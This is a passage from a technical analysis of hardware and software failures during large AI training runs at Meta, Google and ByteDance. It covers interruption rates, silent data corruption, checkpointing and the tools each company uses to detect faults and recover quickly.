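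The hardware share of the total is also unclear. Meta puts it at about 78%, counting suspected hardware problems and unplanned host maintenance. Excluding only software bugs, other software dependencies and unexplained timeouts leaves 356 interruptions, or 85%. Excluding network faults as well leaves 77%. In a later engineering post on hardware reliability, Meta (2025) gives "over 66%" for the Llama 3 models. *Resilient AI*, a set of slides by Rabinovitsj, a Meta vice president of engineering, gives 55.4%. These sources probably define "hardware" differently, so the total of 419 is a safer basis for comparing runs than any of the percentages.

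GPUs were much less reliable than CPUs in this run. Each server had two CPUs, so the job used about 4,096, and CPUs caused only two interruptions. Per chip, GPUs and their memory interrupted the run about 33 times as often. Two CPU failures are too few for a precise ratio, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Part of the reason may be that the hardware was new. An engineering post by Meta says the company raised the power of each H100 to 700 watts without having time to replace the air cooling. It also says that two of the frequent failures on Meta's clusters, bad network cables and GPUs that their server can no longer detect, happen mostly early in a server's life. Rabinovitsj also attributes some of the failures to Meta's early adoption of the hardware. On a later job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that faulty GPU computation had dropped to fourth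 place among the causes of failure.

### Silent data corruption

The six interruptions from silent data corruption are the cases that Meta detected, and there may have been others. In its 2025 post, Meta estimates that about one device in a thousand has such a fault, which would mean around 16 of the 16,384 GPUs. Meta does not say that this estimate comes from the Llama 3 cluster, and some faults appear only with particular data or temperatures.

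According to the post, a wrong result can damage training in two ways. It can produce a NaN ("not a number"), a value that makes every later calculation using it invalid. The NaN spreads from one GPU to the whole cluster and can halt the job. Or the wrong result can look like a normal number. Training then appears to continue, but the model stops improving, and the effects can take weeks or months to become visible.

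Finding the faulty machine can be slow even after a NaN. Engineers run short training tests on smaller and smaller groups of servers until they isolate the faulty one. This works only if the fault recurs during the tests. If they restart from a checkpoint without finding the machine, the job will eventually fail again. Meta concludes that silent faults waste more time than visible ones, so the 1.4% of interruptions they caused could account for a considerably larger share of the lost time.

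### One unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours

Over the 54 days (1,296 hours), the mean time between unexpected interruptions was 3.1 hours. With planned interruptions included, the mean was 2.8 hours. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training jobs running through interruptions, gives a mean time to failure of 2.7 hours for Llama 3. This is close to the mean for all 466 interruptions, so the paper probably counts Meta's planned maintenance as failures.

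The normalized interruption rate is

419 / (54 × 16.384) ≈ 0.47 per 1,000 GPUs per day

This rate is within BLOOM's range of 0.37 to 0.74 and a little below Solar Open's 0.53 to 0.89. It is much more precise because it is based on hundreds of events. If interruptions were independent, the 419 interruptions would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.43 to 0.52, but failures come in clusters, which widens that range somewhat. A projection from failures on older A100 GPUs gives a shorter gap between failures, 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs.

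The calculation assumes that all 16,384 GPUs were in use throughout the 54 days. This is reasonable because Meta's discussion of the failures refers to training on 16,000 GPUs. However, Meta also lists a stage of the run that used 8,192 GPUs. If some of the 54 days fell in that stage, the rate per GPU was higher than 0.47.

Epoch AI's estimate of one H100 failure per 50,000 hours counts all 419 interruptions, including those from software bugs and network cables. That rate is right for predicting how often a job will stop, but it overstates how often the chip itself fails. Counting only the 268 interruptions in the GPU categories gives one failure per 79,000 hours, or about nine years.

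### At most 17 minutes per interruption

Meta did not publish recovery times, but its effective training time sets a limit on them. A tenth of 1,296 hours is just under 130 hours. If the run lost that entire tenth to the 466 interruptions, each one cost

130 × 60 / 466 ≈ 17 minutes

on average. At the speed and batch size Meta reports, a training step took about 6 seconds, so 17 minutes is roughly 160 steps.

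The true average was lower, since effective training time was above 90% and some of the loss may have had other causes, such as pauses for saving checkpoints, but it is hard to tell how much lower. In April 2024, while the 405B model was still training, Meta (2024) announced the smaller Llama 3 models and claimed an overall effective training time of more than 95%. That figure would halve the limit to about 8 minutes if it applied to the 54-day snapshot. But it describes Meta's training runs on two clusters and may include the smaller models, so the 90% is the better basis for the 405B run.

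Rabinovitsj's slides define effective training time as one minus the share of time lost to restarts and lost progress, so the 17 minutes must cover both recovery and rework. The split depends on how often Meta saved checkpoints, which it did not publish. Epoch AI estimates that saving a checkpoint took 2.5 seconds. With an interruption every 2.8 hours, Young's rule gives a save every 3.7 minutes, and saving and rework together take 2.2% of the time. That leaves 7.8% for recovery, or about 13 minutes per interruption. Less frequent saving would have left less time for recovery.

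An average can also hide a few long stops. If the three interruptions that needed significant manual work took 10 hours each (an illustrative figure), they would account for 30 of the 130 hours, and the other 463 interruptions would have to average under 13 minutes. The limit therefore constrains the length of a typical interruption much more tightly than the length of the longest one.

The amount of arithmetic provides a second check, as it did for OPT and BLOOM. Meta says the whole run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, the speed Meta reports for most of the training on 16,384 GPUs, that would take 26.4 million GPU-hours, or 86% of the 30.84 million on Microsoft's page. At the 380 TFLOP/s Meta reports for the stage with long texts, the share would be 90%. The page's total may also include work after the main training run, which would make both percentages too low. The result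 is roughly consistent with Meta's claim and far above the 54 to 61% for OPT.

One more ordinary interruption per day would take up at most about 1.2% of the time in a run like this. The same limit applies to extra interruptions, whatever their cause, only if the software can handle them as easily as ordinary ones.

### How Meta kept recovery short

Staff could not have restarted this job by hand after every interruption. In Lablup's record of Solar Open, the median downtime was 3.3 hours when staff restarted training, longer than the average gap between interruptions on Meta's cluster. At that pace, 466 restarts would have taken 64 days, longer than the snapshot period.

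Meta's software first had to identify the failed machine. A failed GPU or NVLink connection often produced no clear error code, and waiting for NCCL's default ten-minute timeout would have taken more than half of the 17-minute limit.

Meta therefore used PyTorch's flight recorder, a tool that keeps a running record of recent communication between the GPUs, including how long each exchange took and which part of the program requested it. When an exchange stalls for too long, the software saves this record automatically. Engineers can then see which transfers finished and which were still pending, so they know where to look for the fault. Meta could also turn on more detailed recording without restarting the job.

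Meta had modified NCCL for its own clusters and connected it closely to PyTorch, so that PyTorch could track the state of each transfer and stop waiting for a failed one. This could shorten stalls but not prevent them. Even with this system, Meta's table lists seven interruptions as communication timeouts with no known cause.

The next step was to replace the faulty server. The cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, and the 405B run used at most 16,384. Other jobs may have occupied many of the rest, but Meta's engineering posts stress the need for enough spare capacity to restart a large job quickly. Rabinovitsj also describes automatic checks before a job starts. The software counts the GPUs in each server, tries to reset faulty devices and replaces those that still fail. It then tests communication and runs a short training job with known results. These checks lengthen each restart but reduce the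 risk of restarting on another bad server.

Meta says it also shortened the job's start-up time, but gives no figures. Part of that time is spent connecting the GPUs. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), which describes later versions of Meta's communication library, explains that the work of coordinating GPUs at start-up grows with the square of their number. Doubling the cluster would therefore roughly quadruple this work unless engineers changed the method.

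### Faster checkpoints

Saving every three hours, as in BLOOM's training, would have worked very badly for this run. If interruptions were independent and came every 2.8 hours on average, about two-thirds of the intervals between saves would have been interrupted, and each time the run would have lost all the work since the previous save.

Saving more often requires fast storage, because thousands of GPUs write their parts of the checkpoint at the same time. Each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes. Meta's storage system spread 240 petabytes over 7,500 servers and could write 2 terabytes per second continuously, with a peak of 7, but it still reached its limit for short periods during each save. Epoch AI's 2.5-second estimate assumes the continuous speed, which implies a checkpoint of about 5 terabytes, roughly twice the size of BLOOM's for a model with more than twice as many parameters.

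### Maintenance

In a June post, Meta (2024) describes updating its AI clusters with "maintenance trains", which take a small group of servers out of use, install all pending updates and then move on to the next group. The rest of the cluster stays available. Larger groups interrupt training less often but need more spare servers, so Meta worked with its AI teams to choose the size. The trains stop automatically when the spare capacity runs out.

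Meta reports that this maintenance interrupted the 405B run at least once a day. Yet it counts only 47 planned interruptions in 54 days, including those for changes to the configuration and the training data. The 32 cases of unplanned host maintenance probably explain the difference. The two categories total 79 interruptions, or about 1.5 a day.

These 79 are 17% of all 466 interruptions. Planned stops can waste less time than failures, since the operator can save a checkpoint just before stopping and avoid repeating work. Meta's figures do not separate the time lost to each, so the 17-minute limit is an average over both kinds.

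### Slowdowns without an interruption

Meta's count excludes problems that slowed the run without stopping it. These included stragglers, components that still worked but ran slowly, which were hard to find because the symptom was slow communication across a large part of the cluster. Meta built tools that ranked the most suspicious exchanges, and engineers could usually identify the straggler by checking the top few.

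A failed network link can also slow a job without stopping it. Meta sent the traffic between two GPUs as 16 streams over different paths, so that one bad path would carry only part of the data. According to Rabinovitsj's slides, a failed link increases completion time by 33% with this kind of spreading, compared with 100% with the traditional method.

Training speed also varied by 1 to 2% over the day, because GPUs adjust their speed to their temperature and midday was hotter. If the run had averaged 1% below its best speed over the snapshot, it would have lost about 13 hours, as much as 47 interruptions of 17 minutes each.

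Power use varied more than speed. When all the GPUs paused for a checkpoint or waited for communication, or when the whole job started or stopped, the data centre's power draw could change by tens of megawatts at once. At 700 watts each, the 16,384 GPUs alone could draw 11.5 megawatts. Meta says these swings strain the power grid and are a continuing problem for larger runs. Its table lists three power supply failures in individual servers but has no category for a site-wide power cut.

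## Google's TPU training runs

Google trains its largest models on its own TPUs, in its own data centres. It has published figures for the time lost per interruption and the overall share of training time lost, covering the Gemini 1.0 models of 2023 and the Gemini 2.5 models of 2025. It has not published a table of causes, whereas Meta's record for Llama 3 405B lists what failed but not how long recovery took. Google has also published failure rates for TPU v4, the generation of chips used to train the largest Gemini 1.0 model.

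### Replacing 64 chips at a time

A TPU v4 supercomputer, or pod, has 4,096 chips. Four chips share a server, and 16 servers fill a rack. The 64 chips in a rack form a 4×4×4 cube, and copper cables connect neighbouring chips.

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes how optical fibres join the pod's 64 cubes through 48 switches. Small mirrors inside each switch reflect light from one fibre into another, and tilting a mirror connects a different pair of cubes within milliseconds. Every cube has links to all 48 switches, so it can take any position in a job's network. If a chip fails, the operator can replace its cube with a healthy one from anywhere in the pod without changing the network's shape. The switches and fibres make up less than 5% of the supercomputer's cost.

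The previous generation, TPU v3, had fixed cables. A large job needed a block of neighbouring chips that all worked, so one broken server could make a whole section of the machine unusable for such jobs.

Vijaya Kumar, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *LUMION* that replacing whole cubes can require an idle rack of 64 chips to cover a single failed chip. This is the worst case, since one spare cube can cover a failure anywhere in the pod. Their design swaps single chips within a rack and restarts the job in about a second, but the prototype had only four GPUs.

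### Why servers would otherwise need 99.9% availability

Jouppi and colleagues modelled the share of a pod that could do useful work with and without the optical switches. They call this share goodput. It measures how many chips jobs can occupy, so it differs from effective training time. The result depends on server availability, the share of time a server is in working order.

For jobs of 1,024 chips, the pod with switches had a goodput of 75% whether server availability was 99.0% or 99.5%. Jouppi and colleagues found that without the switches, server availability had to reach 99.9% for reasonable goodput.

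A 1,024-chip job needs 256 servers working at the same time. If servers fail independently, the chance of that is each server's availability raised to the 256th power, which is 8% at 99.0% availability, 28% at 99.5% and 77% at 99.9%. With fixed cables, each quarter of the pod could run such a job only that share of the time.

With switches, a broken server disables only its own cube. If each server is available 99.0% of the time, all 16 servers in a cube work 85% of the time, so about 54 of the 64 cubes are ready on average. Three 1,024-chip jobs need 48 cubes, which is 75% of the pod. A fourth would need every cube to work, so the remaining quarter has to serve as a reserve or run smaller jobs.

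An availability of 99.9% allows a server less than nine hours out of service per year, including maintenance, while 99.0% allows more than three and a half days. Larger pods need higher availability. Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has 9,216 chips in 2,304 servers. Without switches, it would need availability above 99.9%, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). At exactly 99.9%, all 2,304 servers would be working at once only 10% of the time.

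### Failure rates in the TPU v4 fleet

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the parts of an average TPU v4 pod fail. The last column of the table lists these rates multiplied by the number of parts.

| Part | Number in a pod | Share that fails each day | Failures per pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1,024 | 0.08% | 0.8 a day |
| Optical links | 6,144 | 0.005% | 0.3 a day |
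| Optical switches | 48 | 0.04% | one every 52 days |

The link failure rate may also cover the copper cables inside each rack, in which case a pod would have more cable failures than the table shows. The failures in the table total about 1.15 a day, or one every 21 hours. That is 0.28 per 1,000 accelerators per day, compared with 0.47 for Llama 3.

This does not show that TPUs are more reliable than GPUs. Meta counted every unexpected interruption of one job, including those from software bugs, while Zu and colleagues counted hardware failures across a fleet in which many machines run small jobs. Counting only the 78% of interruptions that Meta attributes to hardware lowers the Llama 3 rate to 0.37, which is fairly close to the TPU rate.

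Availability of 99.9% would be hard to reach with a failure rate of 0.08% a day, which means a server fails about once every 1,250 days. To stay above 99.9%, it could be out of service for only 1.25 days per failure, even with no planned maintenance. A 99.0% target would allow 12.5 days.

Zu and colleagues report that hardware outages affect only about 1% of training jobs. This figure is easy to misread because most TPU jobs are small. In a one-day sample from November 2022, Jouppi and colleagues found that 43% of them used 64 chips or fewer and only 8% used 2,048 or more. A job that fills several pods for months will have many outages.

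The other figure, 99.98% system availability, measures whether users can get access to working cubes. It does not deduct the time a job spends restarting or repeating steps.

### From a detected fault to a restarted job

A monitoring program on every TPU v4 server continuously checks the chips, their network links and their connection to the server's processor. If it finds a severe problem, it alerts Borg, Google's cluster scheduler. Borg then notifies the affected job, which saves a new checkpoint if it still can. If the notice comes early enough, the job avoids repeating nearly all of the training done since its previous checkpoint.

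Borg then marks the faulty server as unavailable and picks a new set of cubes. Another program sets the mirrors to connect them. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the Gemini 1.0 models, rearranging the cubes takes around 10 seconds. Before the job restarts, each server runs a small test workload and compares its hardware readings with preset limits. If a server fails these checks, Borg chooses other cubes. Otherwise, the job sets up its network and loads the latest checkpoint.

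The faulty server goes to an automated repair process, which calls in a technician if necessary. The server must pass further tests before rejoining the pool. These tests can prevent repeat failures like those Lablup recorded.

When an optical switch fails, every cube in the pod loses one link on each of two opposite faces, so replacing a cube doesn't help. The software instead sends data around the missing links. In tests on a language model, this made each step 2.6% slower, a loss of a little over half an hour per day. Other workloads slowed by 0.5% to 8.6%. The software fixes the routes when a job starts, so a running job probably has to restart once to use the new routes.

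Zu and colleagues do not give the total recovery time. Google's later report on Gemini 2.5 says the wait for healthy machines was 10 minutes or more under the older method.

### Gemini 1.0 and copies in memory

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest Gemini 1.0 model, synchronously across TPU v4 pods in several data centres. It kept a few cubes in each pod out of the job as spares and for maintenance.

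*Gemini* defines goodput as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the job's elapsed time, which matches effective training time. Goodput for Google's largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. The paper compares Gemini with Google's previous large models, PaLM and PaLM 2, so the 85% presumably describes one of them. A run loses 3.6 hours a day at 85% goodput and 43 minutes a day at 97%. Work that takes 100 days without losses would take 118 days at 85% and 103 days at 97%.

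Google attributes the rise to faster recovery. Earlier runs periodically saved checkpoints to storage and loaded them after a failure. During Gemini training, several groups of chips each held a complete copy of the model's state in memory. After a failure, the replacement chips loaded the state from an intact copy.

This method removes two of the losses in the checkpointing formula. All the copies change together at every step, so the job does not stop to save them, and a failure loses roughly the step in progress instead of half a checkpoint interval. Only the recovery time R remains, so the share of time lost is about R/M. With an interruption every 180 minutes, as in the earlier illustrative run, a 3% loss would correspond to a recovery time of 5.4 minutes. Google's actual recovery time is unknown because the report does not give how often the run stopped.

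In-memory copies do not protect against silent data corruption, because the corruption spreads to every copy. In *Gemini*, Google expects such corruption to affect training every week or two. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure alongside Meta's six cases in 54 days, or one every nine days. The figures agree, although Google's is an estimate for an unknown number of chips.

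Tyagi and colleagues trace lasting chip faults to defects that factory tests miss, weak circuits that fail early in use, and ageing. To find faulty chips, Google made its training software deterministic, so the same calculation on healthy hardware always gives exactly the same result. Engineers could then repeat a calculation and treat any difference as a sign of a fault. They also ran test programs on idle machines.

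### Gemini 2.5 with part of the machine missing

For Gemini 2.5, Google moved to TPU v5p chips and trained across several pods of 8,960 chips each, again in more than one data centre. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. At three interruptions an hour, a 10-minute wait after each would have taken up half of the training time.

Google kept the training job running while failed hardware recovered, using a method it calls slice-granularity elasticity. The software divides the TPUs into groups called slices. When a chip fails, the job drops the slice containing it and continues on the others, so each step covers somewhat less training data. Reconfiguring the job took tens of seconds per interruption, and training then ran at about 97% of its normal speed until the failed slice recovered. Meta has since tested its own way of continuing without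 a failed copy of the model.

The speed would fall further if a second slice failed before the first returned. At three failures an hour, at least one slice would be missing much of the time unless slices returned in well under 20 minutes. *Gemini 2.5* does not report how long they took to return.

The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. The rest of the time was split about equally between reconfigurations and rare cases in which elasticity failed. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats, either replays or steps redone after engineers rolled the model back to an earlier state to correct a problem.

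| Use of time | Share of elapsed time |
|---|---|
| New training steps | 89.2% |
| Replays and rollbacks | 4.2% |
| Reconfigurations | 3.3% |
| Cases where elasticity failed | 3.3% |

The 2026 review by Jouppi and colleagues calls the 93% for Gemini 2.5 and the 97% for Gemini 1.0 similar measures. But the 97% counts only useful new steps, and by that definition Gemini 2.5 reached about 89%. Some of the difference comes from engineers choosing to go back and change something, not from hardware. Neither the 93% nor the 89% accounts for the run being slower while a slice was missing. If one slice had been missing throughout, the run would have made about 87% of the progress possible without interruptions.

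The reconfiguration time is consistent with the reported time lost per interruption. A 3.3% loss is about two minutes per hour. With four interruptions an hour, each would take about 30 seconds, including any time needed to bring the slice back into the job.

The rare failures of elasticity took as much time as all the routine reconfigurations combined. Google didn't publish the length of the run or the number of these failures, but if there were ten in a 100-day run, they would have taken 3.3 days in total. Each would have lasted about 8 hours, around a thousand times as long as a routine reconfiguration. An estimate of delay based only on the typical length of an interruption would miss half of this run's downtime.

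### Replaying suspect steps

In Google's earlier large runs, finding a machine with silent data corruption could take many hours. The job stood idle during the search and then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupted.

During Gemini 2.5's training, software monitored measurements from each step and immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious. It then compared the two attempts using checksums, short numbers calculated from each chip's intermediate results. If a chip's results changed, so did its checksums. *Gemini 2.5* reports that this usually identified a chip with intermittent faults within a few minutes, after which the job quickly dropped it.

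The software replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. The other 94% were false alarms, but all the replays together added less than four minutes of computing per day.

Assuming each step took 10 seconds, the run would have had about 20 replays and slightly more than one real case a day. For Gemini 1.0, Google expected only one case every week or two. The later run may have used more chips, and one faulty chip can corrupt several steps before the software removes it. The new method may also catch errors that previously went unnoticed.

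Some errors can still go undetected. The software replays a step only if its measurements look wrong, so a small error may not trigger a replay. Replaying on the same chip would also miss a permanent fault that gives the same wrong answer both times. Tyagi and colleagues describe such faults, in which part of a circuit is stuck at 0 or 1. *Gemini 2.5* claims success only for intermittent faults and does not say whether replays ever moved to different chips.

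### What Google does not publish

Google has not published a table of causes like Meta's for either run, so outside readers cannot tell what share of the stops came from chips, memory, cables, power or software, or what went wrong when elasticity failed. Google also does not report the number of interruptions, the number of chips or the length of the runs, and it does not count planned stops separately.

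Nobody outside Google can calculate a normalized interruption rate for Gemini 2.5 without knowing how many chips it was trained on. The table shows the rates that "multiple times per hour" would imply for different numbers of pods.

| Pods | Chips | Rate at 2 interruptions an hour | Rate at 4 interruptions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,920 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 35,840 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 71,680 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
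| 16 | 143,360 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

At two interruptions an hour, the run would have needed about 102,000 chips, or between 11 and 12 pods, to match Llama 3's rate of 0.47 interruptions per 1,000 chips per day. If Google used only a few pods, its hardware interrupted training several times as often per chip as Meta's did. That is possible, since these were the first models Google trained on TPU v5p, and new hardware tends to fail more. Google may also have counted brief faults that other developers would leave out.

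### Ironwood and later systems

Ironwood adds two on-chip checks for silent data corruption, according to the 2026 review. One is a built-in self-test for the unit that multiplies matrices, the main calculation in training. It runs a set of test patterns during manufacturing, when Google first installs the chip, and again during operation to catch faults that develop later.

The other check, hardware replay, covers the vector unit, which handles most of the remaining arithmetic in many parallel lanes that do the same kind of calculation. In idle moments, the chip repeats a random sample of recent operations from the odd-numbered lanes on the even-numbered ones. A mismatch reveals a fault. Because the repeat runs on different circuits, it can expose a lane that gives the same wrong answer every time.

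Google says that hardware replay does not slow training and has repeatedly found defective chips that passed every other test. The optical switches then take those chips out of service until they are repaired. The review does not include the number of chips caught this way, so the check's effect on training time is unknown.

Google also plans for a substantial reserve. One failed chip or link makes a whole cube unfit for a large job. *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs* (Vasudev and Pichika, 2026) estimates that at least 130 of Ironwood's 144 cubes will be healthy for 95% of the month, and at least 125 for 99%. A job that uses 130 cubes therefore leaves about 10% of the pod as spares. Epoch AI's estimate of the spares for a cluster of a million GPUs was 0.4%, but it assumed that operators would replace single servers. Other users can run smaller jobs on Ironwood's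 spare cubes, including on the good chips in a damaged cube.

The 130-cube figure implies that each cube is healthy about 93.5% of the time, which corresponds to 99.6% for each of its 16 servers, including their chips and links. The server figure is within the range the 2023 paper modelled. Without switches, all 144 cubes would almost never be healthy at once.

Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a design target of over 97% goodput for TPU 8t, the next training chip. In its report on the chip, the technology site ServeTheHome describes a familiar recovery procedure, in which the system drops the bad chip, brings in a spare and restores the job from a checkpoint.

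Google's researchers expect the current approach to work less well on much larger clusters, because every failure still pauses all the chips while the job reconfigures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes dividing the cluster into groups that train separately and exchange parts of the model in the background, so that a failure stops only one group. The groups no longer hold identical parameters at every step, but the paper reports that the resulting models perform about as well.

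The paper simulates failures at a rate of one per chip per year, nearly six times the rate in the Llama 3 run. With 150,000 chips, goodput is 72% without elasticity, 88% with it and 99% with 16 separate groups. With 2.4 million chips, goodput falls to 18%, 40% and 86%, respectively. The paper's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

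## ByteDance's runs on about 10,000 GPUs

ByteDance has published more detail than Google on how it handles failures, including how long each stage takes. Its numbers are easy to misread because some describe one training run and others cover every job on its computing platform.

### MegaScale

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024) describes a run of several weeks on more than 10,000 A100-generation Nvidia GPUs. The job restarted over 100 times. Software automatically found and fixed more than 90% of the faults, and effective training time stayed above 90% of the total.

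A program on each server sent regular status messages to a central controller. If a message showed a problem or did not arrive, the controller paused the job and ran tests on all the servers. It then replaced any that failed and restarted the job from the latest checkpoint. Detection and testing took less than 10 minutes on average, and the job took up to 15 minutes to get back to where it had been before the failure.

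At 25 minutes each, 100 restarts would take 42 hours, or 6% of a four-week run, which is consistent with the reported effective training time. Four weeks is only an illustration, since Jiang and colleagues do not give the run's exact length. The normalized interruption rate would be about 0.36 for a four-week run and 0.48 for a three-week run, the latter almost the same as Llama 3's 0.47.

ByteDance had to shorten start-up before frequent restarts were practical. With standard software, connecting 2,048 GPUs took over 17 minutes, largely because the processes kept waiting for one another. Engineers removed most of those waits and cut the time to under 5 seconds for 2,048 GPUs and under 30 seconds for more than 10,000.

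### Three months on 9,600 GPUs

Wan and colleagues describe ByteDance's later system, ByteRobust, and two runs that used it on 9,600 GPUs of the H100's generation, in 1,200 servers. One run trained a conventional ("dense") model with more than 70 billion parameters for three months. The other spent a month training a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its more than 200 billion parameters for each token. Effective training time reached 97% in the three-month run and was somewhat lower in the other. Late in both runs, effective training time fell slightly when engineers introduced new code for training on long texts and the hardware began to fail more often.

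The paper's most quoted numbers, 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones, cover 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's whole platform over three months, not either of the two runs. An explicit failure leaves an error message or another clear sign of its source, and an implicit one does not. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* puts these counts next to the 97% result, as if all the failures had happened in the 9,600-GPU run. That run would then have had a failure every three minutes, and to lose only 3% of its time, it would have had to recover from each one in about five seconds.

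Even for the platform, the totals are approximate. The explicit failures in Wan and colleagues' table add up to 39,687, and the figure of 5,948 implicit failures leaves out 148 cases of corrupted values that are also classed as implicit in the table.

The two runs had 300 incidents between them. The gaps and rates below assume runs of 90 and 30 days.

| | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
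| Explicit failures | 128 | 72 |
| Implicit failures | 27 | 22 |
| Planned restarts to change code or data | 20 | 31 |
| Average gap between unexpected incidents | 13.9 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Unexpected incidents per 1,000 GPUs per day | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Both rates are below Llama 3's, but they may be underestimates. Wan and colleagues list only incidents resolved by one of four repair mechanisms, which don't include simply restarting on the same servers. If such restarts resolved 22.7% of failures here, as they did across a wider set of large ByteDance jobs, the dense run's rate rises to 0.23.

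A loss of 3% over 90 days is 65 hours, or about 22 minutes for each of the dense run's 175 incidents. One more incident of average length per day would take up about 1.5% of the time. The true average could be higher, because 97% was the run's best level, or lower, because the count may omit some stops.

The planned restarts saved more time than they took. By the end, code changes had made the dense run 1.25 times as fast as at the start, and the other run 1.58 times as fast.

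### What failed

Wan and colleagues sort the platform's incidents by symptom, and many of them did not come from broken hardware. Overloaded CPUs, servers running out of memory and full disks account for 26%. Another 36% are errors in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs, and a bad chip or a bad program can cause these. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses and only 5 of 26 hangs to its users' code.

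*Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about the hardware, breaking down seven months of faults on ByteDance's clusters in 2023.

| Type of fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Memory errors | 38.9% |
| Slow PCIe connection (links GPUs and network cards to the rest of the server) | 6.6% |
| Network card lost | 5.7% |
| GPU lost | 2.0% |
| NVLink error | 1.7% |
| Optical cable error | 0.9% |
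| CUDA execution error | 14.6% |
| GPU execution error | 7.7% |
| Storage system error | 5.7% |
| Server unreachable | 6.0% |
| Other | 10.3% |

The first six rows are hardware faults and add up to 55.8%. Memory errors are by far the largest group, yet GPU memory errors make up only 0.3% of the incidents in Wan and colleagues' table. The hardware was different, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Wan and colleagues count symptoms, and a memory fault often shows up as a CUDA error. Even within *Minder*, the share of memory errors falls to 25.7% in a smaller set of 150 faults for which engineers had confirmed the source.

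In 99% of cases the fault was in a single server, so replacing one server is usually enough. The remaining 1% could include much longer stops.

### From fault to restart

In 2023, ByteDance's engineers needed more than half an hour on average to find a faulty server by hand, and sometimes days. ByteRobust is designed to detect the fault before the training software times out. It checks the GPUs, network and operating system every 2 to 30 seconds, without adding work to the GPUs.

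| Step | Older method | ByteRobust |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a lost GPU | about 10 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Detect a crashed network card | about 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Detect a failed network switch | about 10 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Resolve a CUDA error | 518 seconds, if tests find it | 93 seconds on average, 600 at most |
| Resolve a corrupted value | 2 hours, if tests find it | 71 minutes on average, 2 hours at most |
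| Restart after a code change (16,384 GPUs) | 768 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Pause training to save a checkpoint (16,384 GPUs) | 13 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The older detection time is the software's default timeout, which Wan and colleagues give as 10 minutes in one place and 30 in another. In the two "resolve" rows, the older method's figures are how long the hardware tests ran, while ByteRobust's are the time from locating the fault to restarting, so the two methods' figures are not quite comparable.

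Deng, Shi and colleagues built an earlier detection tool, also called Minder, which looks for a server whose measurements differ from those of all the others. Its reported reaction time of 3.6 seconds covers only fetching and processing the data. The tool ran about every 8 minutes and waited for an anomaly to last 4 minutes, so an alert would have come roughly 4 to 12 minutes after the fault.

ByteRobust's response to a fault depends on how clearly the evidence points to one server. If a GPU or disk disappears, it removes the server immediately. Network links often recover by themselves, so it waits for a second alert within about five minutes. If the job crashes and no server is clearly at fault, ByteRobust tests the GPUs, then the connections inside each server, then the connections between neighbouring servers. If every server passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts on the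 same machines. If the job crashes again, it undoes the latest changes to the training code.

As a last resort, ByteRobust replays a small version of the job on groups of servers. With 24 servers, for example, it tests six groups of four at once. If one group fails, it regroups the servers to put those four in different groups and tests again. The faulty server is the one in both failing groups. Two rounds are enough for a cluster of any size, whereas repeatedly halving 1,200 servers would take 11. The method works only if the fault recurs in both tests and only one server is faulty.

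Replay was rarely necessary in 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs. Immediate removal resolved 32.5% of failures, undoing code changes resolved 9.2%, and 1.2% needed a replay. These percentages would fit a total of only 163 failures, in which case two needed a replay.

ByteRobust tests its spare servers and installs the training software on them in advance, so they can join the job as soon as they are needed. ByteDance estimates how often servers fail and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, assuming that failures are independent. It keeps two spares for 128 servers and four for 1,024. These reserves imply that about 0.12% of servers fail each day. The dense run's 128 explicit failures on 1,200 servers in 90 days give the same rate, although ByteDance calculated the reserves for a different type of server.

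Four spare servers are 0.4% of 1,024, the same share as in Epoch AI's estimate for a million GPUs. Alibaba keeps 6% of its GPUs in reserve, according to *TrainMover*.

The restart itself is faster because ByteRobust leaves the healthy servers' software environment in place. On 8,192 GPUs, ByteDance's older full restart took 10.6 minutes, and restarting in place after a code change took 54 seconds. *TrainMover* reports 6.5 minutes for a full restart of the same size at a large cloud provider, including 4.5 minutes spent loading the checkpoint, connecting the GPUs and warming up. Wan and colleagues call their figure "scheduling time", so it may leave out some of that work. Non-urgent code changes wait up to 24 hours for the next failure, which avoids a separate stop.

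ByteRobust can also save a checkpoint at every step, in the server's main memory and on another server, while slowing training by less than 0.9%. After a failure, the run then has to repeat only about one step.

These steps add up to a few minutes for an ordinary fault, well under the dense run's average of 22 minutes per incident. Failures that take longer to notice or locate probably account for much of the difference.

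### Failures without an error message

An implicit failure can be a hang, a slowdown or a corrupted value. Across the platform, ByteDance recorded 5,506 hangs, 442 slowdowns and 148 cases in which a calculation produced NaN, which together made up 11% of all incidents. In the two long runs, 49 of the 249 unexpected incidents (20%) were implicit failures, and all 49 were hangs or slowdowns.

A faulty GPU is hard to locate because the GPUs waiting for it look stuck too. Silent data corruption, which Google and Meta also found in their runs, is no easier to trace. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of tests to find the GPUs responsible.

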